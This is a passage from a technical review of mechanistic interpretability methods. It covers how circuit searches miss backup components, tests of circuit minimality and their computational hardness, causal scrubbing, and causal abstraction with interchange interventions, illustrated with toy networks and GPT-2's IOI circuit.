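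Most of their evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models, where 68 of 81 components had a slope clearly different from zero. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes. The fit does not rule out other smooth curves, but if a line is roughly right, these heads already respond to the name movers in the intact network, so even an explanation of normal operation should mention them.

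### Why common searches miss backups

Most automated searches find circuits by changing one component or connection at a time. A search can start from a normal run of the network and corrupt one activation by swapping in its value from an altered input. It can also start from a run on the altered input and restore one activation to its normal value. In 2025, Chen and colleagues explained what each approach misses by describing how connections combine:

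- AND: the receiving component is active only if all its inputs are active.
- OR: it is active if at least one input is active.
- ADDER: each input adds to its activity separately.

The table shows what happens to a component with two inputs. Both inputs are 1 in the normal run and 0 in the altered run.

| Gate | Normal run, one input corrupted | Altered run, one input restored |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
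| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Corrupting one input in a normal run misses OR gates, because the other input keeps the component active. Restoring one input in an altered run misses AND gates, because one input is not enough to activate the component. Both approaches detect ADDER gates. Most searches corrupt normal runs, so they tend to leave out redundant paths.

Some of these searches do find one input to an OR gate. ACDC, for example, permanently removes each connection that seems unimportant before testing the next. Once it has removed one input, the other becomes essential and stays in the circuit. The search order determines which input stays, so runs that use different orders can give different circuits for the same network.

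Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search and compare the results. They label a connection AND if only the corrupting search finds it, OR if only the restoring search finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two searches have to return about the same number of connections, because otherwise some ADDER connections would appear only in the longer list and be mislabeled.

To check the labels, they removed connections in GPT-2 small and measured how much the receiving component affected the output. For a typical AND gate, the effect fell from 0.50 to 0.04 or less when they removed either input. For an OR gate, the effect barely changed (from 0.28 to 0.27) until they removed both inputs. For an ADDER gate, removing one input roughly halved the effect.

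The combined search also gave more complete circuits. When EAP, a gradient-based search, selected 1,000 connections, removing the circuit lowered accuracy on the IOI task to 0.39 if the search had only corrupted normal runs, and to 0.26 if it had used both approaches. The two circuits were about equally sufficient. On Wang and colleagues' criterion, with 30 random choices of K, the average gap was 0.3 for the combined method and between 1.2 and 1.6 for the three standard searches. This is a clear improvement, but random choices of K had failed to expose the problems with the original IOI circuit.

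Real components rarely behave as pure gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that the effect of corrupting a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. The term is negative for an OR gate, positive for an AND gate and zero for an ADDER gate. Restoring one name mover head's activation raised the logit difference by 2.58, while corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29. This head ranks first by the effect of restoring it, but a search that only corrupts normal runs would rank it twelfth.

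The three gates also do not cover every possibility. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify an XOR gate, which is active when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Changing one input changes the output in both kinds of run, so the method would label the connections as ADDER.

A fully dormant backup is even harder to find. Both inputs to an OR gate are active in the normal run, but the dormant backup B₂ is inactive because B₁ suppresses it. Neither corrupting B₂ nor restoring it to its normal, inactive value has any effect. Gong and colleagues prove the related result that measurements of single components in the intact network can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant component.

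They solve this by removing the main components first. They measure how much each remaining head affects the output before and after this removal, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With the three name movers removed from GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best ranking based on the intact network.

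Gong and colleagues then added their top eight heads to a circuit without backups and applied the completeness criterion, with K set to the three name movers. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' full circuit and 0.50 after adding eight random heads. A simpler ranking, which chose heads with large effects after the removal whether or not those effects had grown, reduced the gap to 0.18. Yet knocking out the heads it chose, along with the name movers, produced results much less like those from knocking out the documented backups. A small gap for one choice of K therefore does not establish that the added heads are the right ones. Researchers must also know which components to remove first, so the method can find backups for a known mechanism but not a separate mechanism that nobody has thought to look for.

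## Testing minimality by searching for parts that are not needed

A circuit that includes the whole network passes every test of sufficiency and completeness, because it behaves exactly as the network does. Those tests therefore cannot rule out a circuit with many irrelevant parts. Minimality tests check for parts that the circuit does not need.

### Whether each part makes a difference

The obvious test is to remove one component at a time, but this can miss a useful component if others do the same job. Wang and colleagues therefore remove some of the others first. A component *v* in circuit C passes their test if there is some set K of other components in C for which

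|F(C \ (K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. This is the change in the score from removing *v* when K is already gone. The circuit is minimal if every component passes for some choice of K.

For most heads in the IOI circuit, K was the rest of the head's own class. For example, three heads detect the repeated name. Removing two of them left the circuit with an average logit difference of 1.90, and removing the third lowered it to 0.60. All 26 heads passed because removing each one after its K changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the intact network's 3.56.

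Some heads barely passed. Two backup heads changed the logit difference by only 0.04, from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after Wang and colleagues had removed all the name movers and negative heads. One of the three main name movers passed because removing it, with the other two already gone, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so in that setting it was reducing the model's preference for the right answer. The formula ignores the direction of the change, which allows the negative name movers to pass but also allows a component to pass without having the effect that the explanation attributes to it.

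The minimality criterion is much easier to meet than the completeness criterion because a single K is enough for each head, while completeness requires a small gap for every K. There are about 34 million possible choices of K for each head in the IOI circuit.

### Verdicts on the toy networks

In the cancelling-pair network, Y = A + 1 − 1, node A alone is sufficient, so a good test should reject the two constants. Wang and colleagues' test accepts them under zero ablation. With the circuit {A, +1, −1} and K empty, removing the +1 node makes the output X − 1 and removing the −1 node makes it X + 1, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0 in both cases. Removing A makes the output always 0, which is right half the time, so all three nodes pass.

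Under mean ablation, both constants fail the minimality test and A passes. A constant node always equals its average, so replacing it with that average changes nothing, whatever K is. Resampling gives the same result, because the constants have the same values on every input.

In the OR network with zero ablation, both parts of the circuit {A, B} pass the test, even though {A} is sufficient by itself. When K is {B}, A alone has an accuracy of 1.0, and removing it lowers accuracy to 0.5, so A passes. B passes by the same argument. The circuit still fails the stricter requirement that no smaller part of it be sufficient. With resampling from a random input, {A} has an accuracy of only 0.75, compared with 1.0 for {A, B}, so the circuit meets the stricter requirement too if 0.75 does not count as sufficient.

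| Circuit | Ablation | Wang and colleagues' test | No smaller part is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, +1, −1} | Zero | passes | fails |
| {A, +1, −1} | Mean or resample | fails | fails |
| {A, B} in the OR network | Zero | passes | fails |
| {A, B} in the OR network | Resample | passes | passes |

Under zero ablation, a complete explanation of the OR network has to include both nodes, but the stricter form of minimality allows only one, so no circuit can satisfy both requirements. Wang and colleagues' criterion avoids this conflict because a circuit that contains both nodes satisfies it.

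### Four strengths of minimality

Hadad and colleagues define minimality relative to a yes-or-no test of sufficiency, which the researcher chooses. A sufficient circuit C is

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it insufficient;
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it insufficient;
- subset-minimal if no smaller circuit inside it is sufficient;
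- cardinally minimal if no sufficient circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

All four definitions count components, although one can also measure an explanation's size in bits or proof steps.

Their six-node network separates the four strengths. It has two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its nodes are

*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, *v*₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Equal nodes cancel in pairs, so the output is always *x*₂. Removing a node means setting it to 0, and a circuit is sufficient only if it gives the right output on every input.

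| Circuit | Strongest form it meets | Why it meets no stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| {*v*₁, *v*₆} | quasi-minimal | removing *v*₆ changes nothing |
| {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} | locally minimal | *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel, so removing both changes nothing |
| {*v*₂, *v*₄} | subset-minimal | *v*₁ alone is sufficient and smaller |
| {*v*₁} | cardinally minimal | there is no stronger form |

Under zero ablation, the circuit {A, +1, −1} resembles the second row, because removing either constant alone breaks it but removing both does not. The circuit {A, B} in the OR network is not even quasi-minimal under zero ablation, because removing either node alone does not break it. Wang and colleagues' test therefore accepts a circuit that has none of the four strengths of minimality.

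Some recent studies test minimality only by removing one component at a time. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which examines transformers that find formulas to fit data, calls a circuit minimal if removing any one component leaves it performing worse than the full network by a set amount. This kind of test can detect a useless component, but not a group of components whose effects cancel out.

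### Circuits with a proof of minimality

A common way to find a small circuit is to start with the whole network and remove each component in turn if the rest remains sufficient. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating this until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. The number of sufficiency checks grows with the square of the number of components.

One pass guarantees the stronger property of subset-minimality if sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. Then, if the search could not remove a component earlier, it still cannot remove it after the circuit has shrunk. The cancelling-pair network violates this condition under zero ablation, because {A} is sufficient but {A, +1} is not.

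Hadad and colleagues make sufficiency monotonic by testing it more strictly. The circuit has to stay close to the network for every input in a continuous region and for every combination of values that the ablated components could take on inputs from that region or a larger one. Adding a component to the circuit then restores a value that the test already covered, so it cannot break the circuit.

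One way to search for the smallest circuit in the whole network is to look for "blocking sets", groups of components that leave no sufficient circuit when removed together. A sufficient circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If sufficiency is monotonic, the smallest set of components that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. In the OR network under zero ablation, the only blocking set is {A, B}, so one node is enough. Under resampling, {A} and {B} are each blocking sets, so the circuit needs both nodes.

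Even a partial list of the blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In experiments with blocking sets of up to three components, some circuits from the one-pass search matched this bound, which proves they were as small as possible.

The guarantees hold only for the chosen input region, tolerance and unit of description. When Hadad and colleagues checked sufficiency on sampled inputs alone, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, compared with all the circuits that had proofs. For handwritten digits, the proofs raised the average time per circuit from 0.31 seconds to about ten minutes, and the average size from 12.6 to 15.8 neurons. The experiments covered small image classifiers, and the tools that produce these proofs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

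### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with network size. Their results concern MLPs, not whole transformers. They distinguish circuits that must match the network on one given input from circuits that must match it on every possible input.

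| Circuit to find | Matching on one input | Matching on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, with at most *u* neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Subset-minimal, with at most *u* neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Subset-minimal, of any size | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal, of any size | polynomial time | open |

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-complete or NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the network's size. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. Adolfi and colleagues also show that the problems remain hard for shallow networks, and that no efficient method can reliably come close to the smallest size.

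A quasi-minimal circuit for one input is easy to find because the whole network is sufficient and the empty circuit normally is not. If one removes neurons in any fixed order, at some point removing one more must break the circuit, and a binary search finds such a point quickly. The circuit just before that point may still contain many neurons that it does not need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which removes one part at a time, is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps explain why published circuits are often not minimal.

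These are worst-case results, so trained networks could be easier to analyse, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers can translate the problems marked NP-complete into logic puzzles for which good solvers exist, though these solvers aren't guaranteed to be fast.

Exhaustive search is possible when the circuit is small enough. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) studied six language models, each with 144 attention heads. In five of them, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient, with a threshold of 0.9 on a score based on swapping activations between inputs. This is strong evidence of minimality at that threshold, but the threshold matters, because a pair's score can cross it and change the size of the smallest circuit while the model's behaviour hardly changes. In one model, the best pair's score crossed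 a threshold of 0.95 twice during the last 250,000 training steps, while accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

When a circuit is too large to test exhaustively, researchers have to make a weaker claim or change the network. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes groups of heads rather than claiming that its 189 heads are minimal. *Circuit Condensation* retrains networks until their circuits are small enough for exhaustive tests.

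### Unneeded connections in published circuits

Wang and colleagues' test does not specify how large a change must be to count. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set the cut-off by measuring the effect of removing connections that are probably irrelevant. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to get a reference distribution.

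The test then removes each of the circuit's own connections in turn. A connection counts as unnecessary if, after correcting for testing many connections, there is statistically significant evidence that its effect does not exceed 90% of the reference effects. The circuit fails if any of its connections counts as unnecessary.

Shi and colleagues applied this and two other strict tests to six circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the network are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is statistically related to the intact network's performance.

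| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" characters (compiled) | passes | passes | passes |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | passes | passes | passes |
| Completing a repeated sequence | fails | passes | passes |
| IOI | fails | fails | fails |
| Naming a later year | fails | fails | fails |
| Completing Python documentation | fails | fails | unclear |

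The two compiled circuits come from transformers built to run a known program, so their success suggests that the tests work as intended. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Python circuit is minimal. Its main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that the circuit failed the minimality test and that fewer than half of its connections had a significant effect.

Despite these failures, the circuits for IOI and for naming a later year reproduced the network's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the network, so they are not arbitrary. But they contain superfluous connections. Shi and colleagues removed connections from each circuit, starting with those that had the smallest effect. The circuit for naming a later year could lose about half of its connections, and the IOI circuit about 20%, with little change in how closely they matched the network.

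*Certified Circuits* (2026) supports this with a different search method. On the IOI task, its circuits were as accurate as those from a standard gradient-based search but used 58% fewer connections. On the task of naming a later year, they used 75% fewer. Both methods' circuits were 100% accurate, however, so some of the missing connections could still affect how strongly the network prefers the right answer.

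Shi and colleagues' test has the opposite weakness to Wang and colleagues'. It removes one connection at a time from an otherwise complete circuit, so both halves of a redundant pair can appear unnecessary. Deleting every connection that fails the test could therefore break the circuit, as deleting both A and B would break the OR network.

### How much of a group of neurons is needed

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. With 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead, that probability was 0.91.

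The comparison shows that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are needed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated this question in three smaller models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters). Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons, so the results apply to this kind of demonstration, not to that particular group.

The study used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba, then Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

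| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset, range (median) | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 (4) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 (2) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 (2) | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in the Qwen model, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it. Yavuz identified these subsets from the logits and did not check whether the models would write the other answer.

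The neurons' effects were mostly additive, which helps explain why small and disjoint subsets were so common. Suppose four neurons each lower the right answer's lead by 2. If the lead is 3, any two of them flip the answer, so there are two disjoint pairs. If the lead is 5, it takes three neurons, and any two groups of three must overlap. The same group of four therefore looks much less replaceable when the lead is 5 than when it is 3.

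The data fit this pattern. Disjoint flipping subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This need not conflict with the small subsets in Yavuz's study. Yavuz inserted activations that favoured a particular wrong answer, and the models could answer only about half of the two-step questions, so they were often unsure to begin with.

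The effects were also fairly specific to each question. A group had similar effects on rephrased versions of its own question. When applied to a different question, with activations from that question's own first step, it typically lowered the lead by only 9% to 18%. However, inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically lowered the lead by 85% or more. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

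A second experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying any information specific to the question. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons by their effect under zero ablation. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons lowered it by 24%.

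But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions, the lead changed by about 1% or less. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Like the constants in the cancelling-pair network, these neurons supply a value the model needs, but the experiment gave no evidence that they help tell one capital from another.

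## Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a component matters for a behaviour, but not what the component computes. Wang and colleagues' explanation of the IOI task claims that 26 heads matter and describes what they do. The circuit could pass every ablation test even if some of those descriptions were wrong.

Testing a description requires more selective replacement. If a head carries only the information that "John" is repeated, replacing its activation with its value on any other sentence that repeats "John" should leave the output unchanged. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this idea into a general test called causal scrubbing.

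### What a hypothesis has to specify

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, define a hypothesis as three things:

- G, a graph of the network's computation;
- I, an interpretation graph, whose nodes compute properties that a person can understand;
- c, a map that matches each node of I with a different node of G.

Every connection in I must have a counterpart in G. Each match is a claim that the matched part of the network depends on the input only through the property it is matched to. According to the hypothesis, any part of G without a counterpart in I is irrelevant. The map shows where each property is in the network, but not how the network encodes it.

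In their example, a network receives three numbers and has nodes A, B and C, which all feed into node D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is, while the third number and C are irrelevant.

### The resampling algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. It works backwards from the output:

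1. Choose a reference input at random and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. For each relevant node that feeds into the current one, choose a random input on which the interpretation gives that node the same value as on the reference input.
3. For all the irrelevant nodes that feed into the current one, choose a single random input and use their activations on it.
4. Move to each relevant node in turn, treat its newly chosen input as the reference, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until reaching the network's input.
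5. Compute the output from this mixture of activations and score it against the answer kept in step 1.

The final score is an average over many reference inputs.

Suppose the reference input in the example is (5, 6, 7). At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so D may use any other input for which that is true, such as (1, 9, 2). Node A then needs an input whose first number, like the 1 in (1, 9, 2), is not greater than 3, such as (2, 8, 5). Node B needs an input whose second number, like the 9, is greater than 3, such as (0, 4, 6). A therefore receives 2 as its first number and B receives 4 as its second, while their other numbers and everything that reaches C come from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, D should still give the same answer as it does for (5, 6, 7).

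The algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, so its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### The loss-recovered score

Chan and colleagues report the result as a percentage of loss recovered. Loss measures how bad a network's predictions are, and the score places the scrubbed network on a scale between random pairing and the intact network:

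(L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(network))

L(shuffled) is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers among the inputs. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss to L(shuffled). The score can also fall outside this range.

The same formula works with accuracy in place of loss. In the OR network, one hypothesis is that A carries X and B is irrelevant. Scrubbing keeps A's value and resamples B, which gives an accuracy of 0.75, as in the sufficiency test. The intact network has an accuracy of 1 and chance is 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 50%.

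| Network | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A and B are both irrelevant | 0.5 | 0% |
| OR | A carries X, B is irrelevant | 0.75 | 50% |
| OR | A and B both carry X | 1.0 | 100% |
| Cancelling pair | A carries X, the constants are irrelevant | 1.0 | 100% |
| Cancelling pair | A carries X, both constants matter | 1.0 | 100% |

The score drops when a hypothesis leaves out B, but including the useless constants does not change it. Causal scrubbing can therefore detect an incomplete explanation but not one that includes too much. It also fails to detect fully dormant backups, which stay inactive under resampling.

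### A network that checks parentheses

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer has three layers of two heads each and was 99.99% accurate on the random strings they used.

Earlier analysis had suggested that the network makes two checks. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Head 2.1 reads the string from right to left and checks that every opening parenthesis has a closing one to its right. A string is balanced if it passes both checks.

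| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts, head 2.1 checks the order | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 93% |
| As above, with details of how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count | 88% |
| As the 93% version, with details of what head 2.1 uses at each position | 77% |
| The same details, corrected for how an earlier head really spreads its attention | 84% |
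| All the claims together | 72% |

The improvement from 88% to 93% supports the claim about the opening parenthesis. But the researchers could not have known from the original 88% alone that they had described the two heads wrongly. Most strings with equal counts also start correctly or fail for some other reason, so the wrong property was a good substitute for the right one. When two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish them.

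The 72% score is also hard to interpret. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the intact network and 4.30 for shuffled answers. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. On the same scale it would score 87%, more than the full hypothesis. The network makes very confident predictions, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and shuffling its answers produces an unusually bad baseline. The hypothesis looks better when measured by accuracy, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right about 74% of the time.

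### Induction heads

The second test concerned induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. For example, a network may split "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed it last time and copies it.

An attention head does this by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position to decide where to attend, then copying a value vector from there. In the standard account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the tokens at their own positions. Its keys come from an earlier head that passes each position the token before it, so the query "urs" matches the position just after the earlier "urs".

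Chan and colleagues tested this account in a small two-layer, attention-only language model, using text in which induction is often useful. They scored it on a scale where 0% was the loss when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text (0.213) and 100% was the intact network's loss (0.160).

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
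| Add the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave the most important first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allow for unusual behaviour in the head that passes on the previous token | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

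The standard account was far from complete. The heads used more context than that account describes, including matches of more than one token. The 91% version scored highest, but partly because it did not specify what several heads do. Chan and colleagues therefore went on to the more specific versions, which explain more of the mechanism but score slightly lower.

In a comment on the published version of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, one author regretted having thought that the percentage scores were easy to interpret, and wrote "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. A later review by an author described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which had led the group to stop working on it. Another commenter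 noted more success with very small models, including an explanation of how one performs modular arithmetic that had held up well.

### False hypotheses that pass

A low score shows that something is wrong with a hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can still score well, partly because errors can cancel. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) describes a network that adds up a list of numbers but always outputs a total that is 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the network doesn't use it.

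Scrubbing replaces the last number with a random choice of 1 or −1. Half the time the value stays the same, so the error is still 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which lowers the total by 2 and makes it correct. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error grows to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This cancellation is more likely when the network performs badly, because scrubbing can then correct some of its mistakes.

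Measuring the change on each input separately would expose the problem. Chan and colleagues averaged over inputs because a network's output can include random interference between features, and they did not want to require an explanation of that noise. Averaging makes sense if the aim is to explain why the network does well overall, but it allows explanations that are wrong about individual inputs.

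A hypothesis can also leave out two mechanisms that offset each other and still match the model's output. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the right token's logit, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head gives the correct total of 10. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are inhibiting heads.

In a more extreme case, the interpretation supplies answers that the network doesn't have. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that must guess the last bit of a scrambled number or say "I don't know". The network guesses in easy mode, where the penalty for a wrong guess is small, and says "I don't know" in hard mode, where the penalty is large. The false hypothesis is that it outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode.

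When the correct answer in hard mode is 1, scrubbing may swap in any input for which the hypothesis predicts the output 1. Half of these are easy inputs on which the network happened to guess 1. The scrubbed network therefore answers half of the hard questions correctly, although the real network answers none of them.

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two descriptions of a node that always give the same result. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* uses a network that takes two positive numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and decides whether 1/*x*₀ is smaller than 1/*x*₁. The hypothesis that it checks whether *x*₀ is larger than *x*₁ gets a perfect score, although the network never compares the two numbers directly. Similarly, the hypothesis "this part sorts a list" fits every sorting method. A commenter replied that a hypothesis can avoid this by matching each step of a particular sorting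 method with a separate part of the network. It would then fail if the network used another method.

But the score gives researchers no reason to add such detail. A hypothesis with a single node, "the whole network produces its output", scores 100% and explains nothing, while more detailed hypotheses usually score lower. Sometimes adding detail raises the score without improving the explanation. In the parentheses experiments, splitting the activation at each position into separately resampled parts raised the score from 77% to 84%. Chan and colleagues concluded that this was not a real improvement. The whole activations contained evidence of unbalanced strings that the hypothesis missed, and mixing parts from different inputs diluted that evidence.

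They proposed letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes much. In the example with the inhibiting head, the opponent would add that head, and the predicted logit would fall by 3. This would deal with the counterexamples they knew of, but they had no solution for cases where the opponent divides the network into parts that are incompatible with the original graph.

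### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the interpretation's values unchanged. A related method, the interchange intervention, also makes replacements that should change the output, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers run the network on a base input, replace one activation with its value on a source input, and make the corresponding change in the proposed algorithm. The network and the algorithm should then produce the same output.

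Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a node H holds the sum of the first two. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, replacing H's base value with its source value, 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the base's third number gives 12. If the network's H holds the sum of the first two numbers, the same replacement makes the network output 12 too. If H instead holds the sum of the last two, its source value is 5 + 7 = 12, and adding the base's first number gives 13. Without the replacement, the network outputs the correct total in both cases, so its outputs can't distinguish them.

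Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements after which the algorithm's output matches the network's. The algorithm "A carries X, and the output is A" has an accuracy of 0.75 on the OR network. When the base is 1 and the source is 0, the algorithm predicts 0, but the network outputs 1 because B is still 1. The outputs match for the other three combinations of base and source. Comparing outputs input by input also prevents errors from cancelling. The false hypothesis about the network that adds 2 would fail, because the output it predicts never equals the network's.

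The theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that interventions on the two have corresponding effects. This means that changing the network and then mapping the result to the algorithm gives the same answer as mapping the change first and then making it in the algorithm.

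In the simplest version, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. But networks often spread a variable across neurons that also carry other variables. Suppose two neurons have the values

*h*₁ = X + Z, *h*₂ = X − Z

Neither neuron carries X alone, but half their sum is X and half their difference is Z. To change X without changing Z, one can convert the activations to (X, Z), replace X with its value X′ from the source input, and convert back to (X′ + Z, X′ − Z). The conversion from activations to (X, Z) is called an alignment map, and it has to be reversible.

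Finding the right alignment is difficult. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an introduction to the method by its developers at Stanford AI Lab, notes that testing the wrong alignments can miss real causal structure. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher tested the wrong alignments. Distributed alignment search addresses this by learning the alignment map from data, usually restricting it to be linear, as in the example.

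### When the map can fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction like this, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has some activation that produces it.

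An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the map can assign each activation the values the algorithm's variables take on that input. If some of those values are then replaced, the map can convert the new values back into an activation that makes the network give the predicted output. The algorithm then matches the network perfectly, even if the network never computed any of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

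In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task in language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. When they repeated earlier experiments on a simpler task with sufficiently powerful maps, the reported difference between layers disappeared. A perfect score may therefore come from the map rather than the network.

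One reply is to allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that this keeps the test from being empty. But the test then assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they store some concepts non-linearly. A linear test would miss an algorithm that uses those concepts. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a more flexible map can find more of what the network encodes but makes success less informative, and there is no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

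Their own results suggest another reply, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match on the IOI task as training progressed. The complexity of the map therefore carries information about the network, even if the best achievable accuracy does not. Researchers can report accuracy for maps of several complexities and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the trained network can be matched with a much simpler map than the untrained copy, that is better evidence than a perfect score alone, though it doesn't rule out that other algorithms fit equally well.

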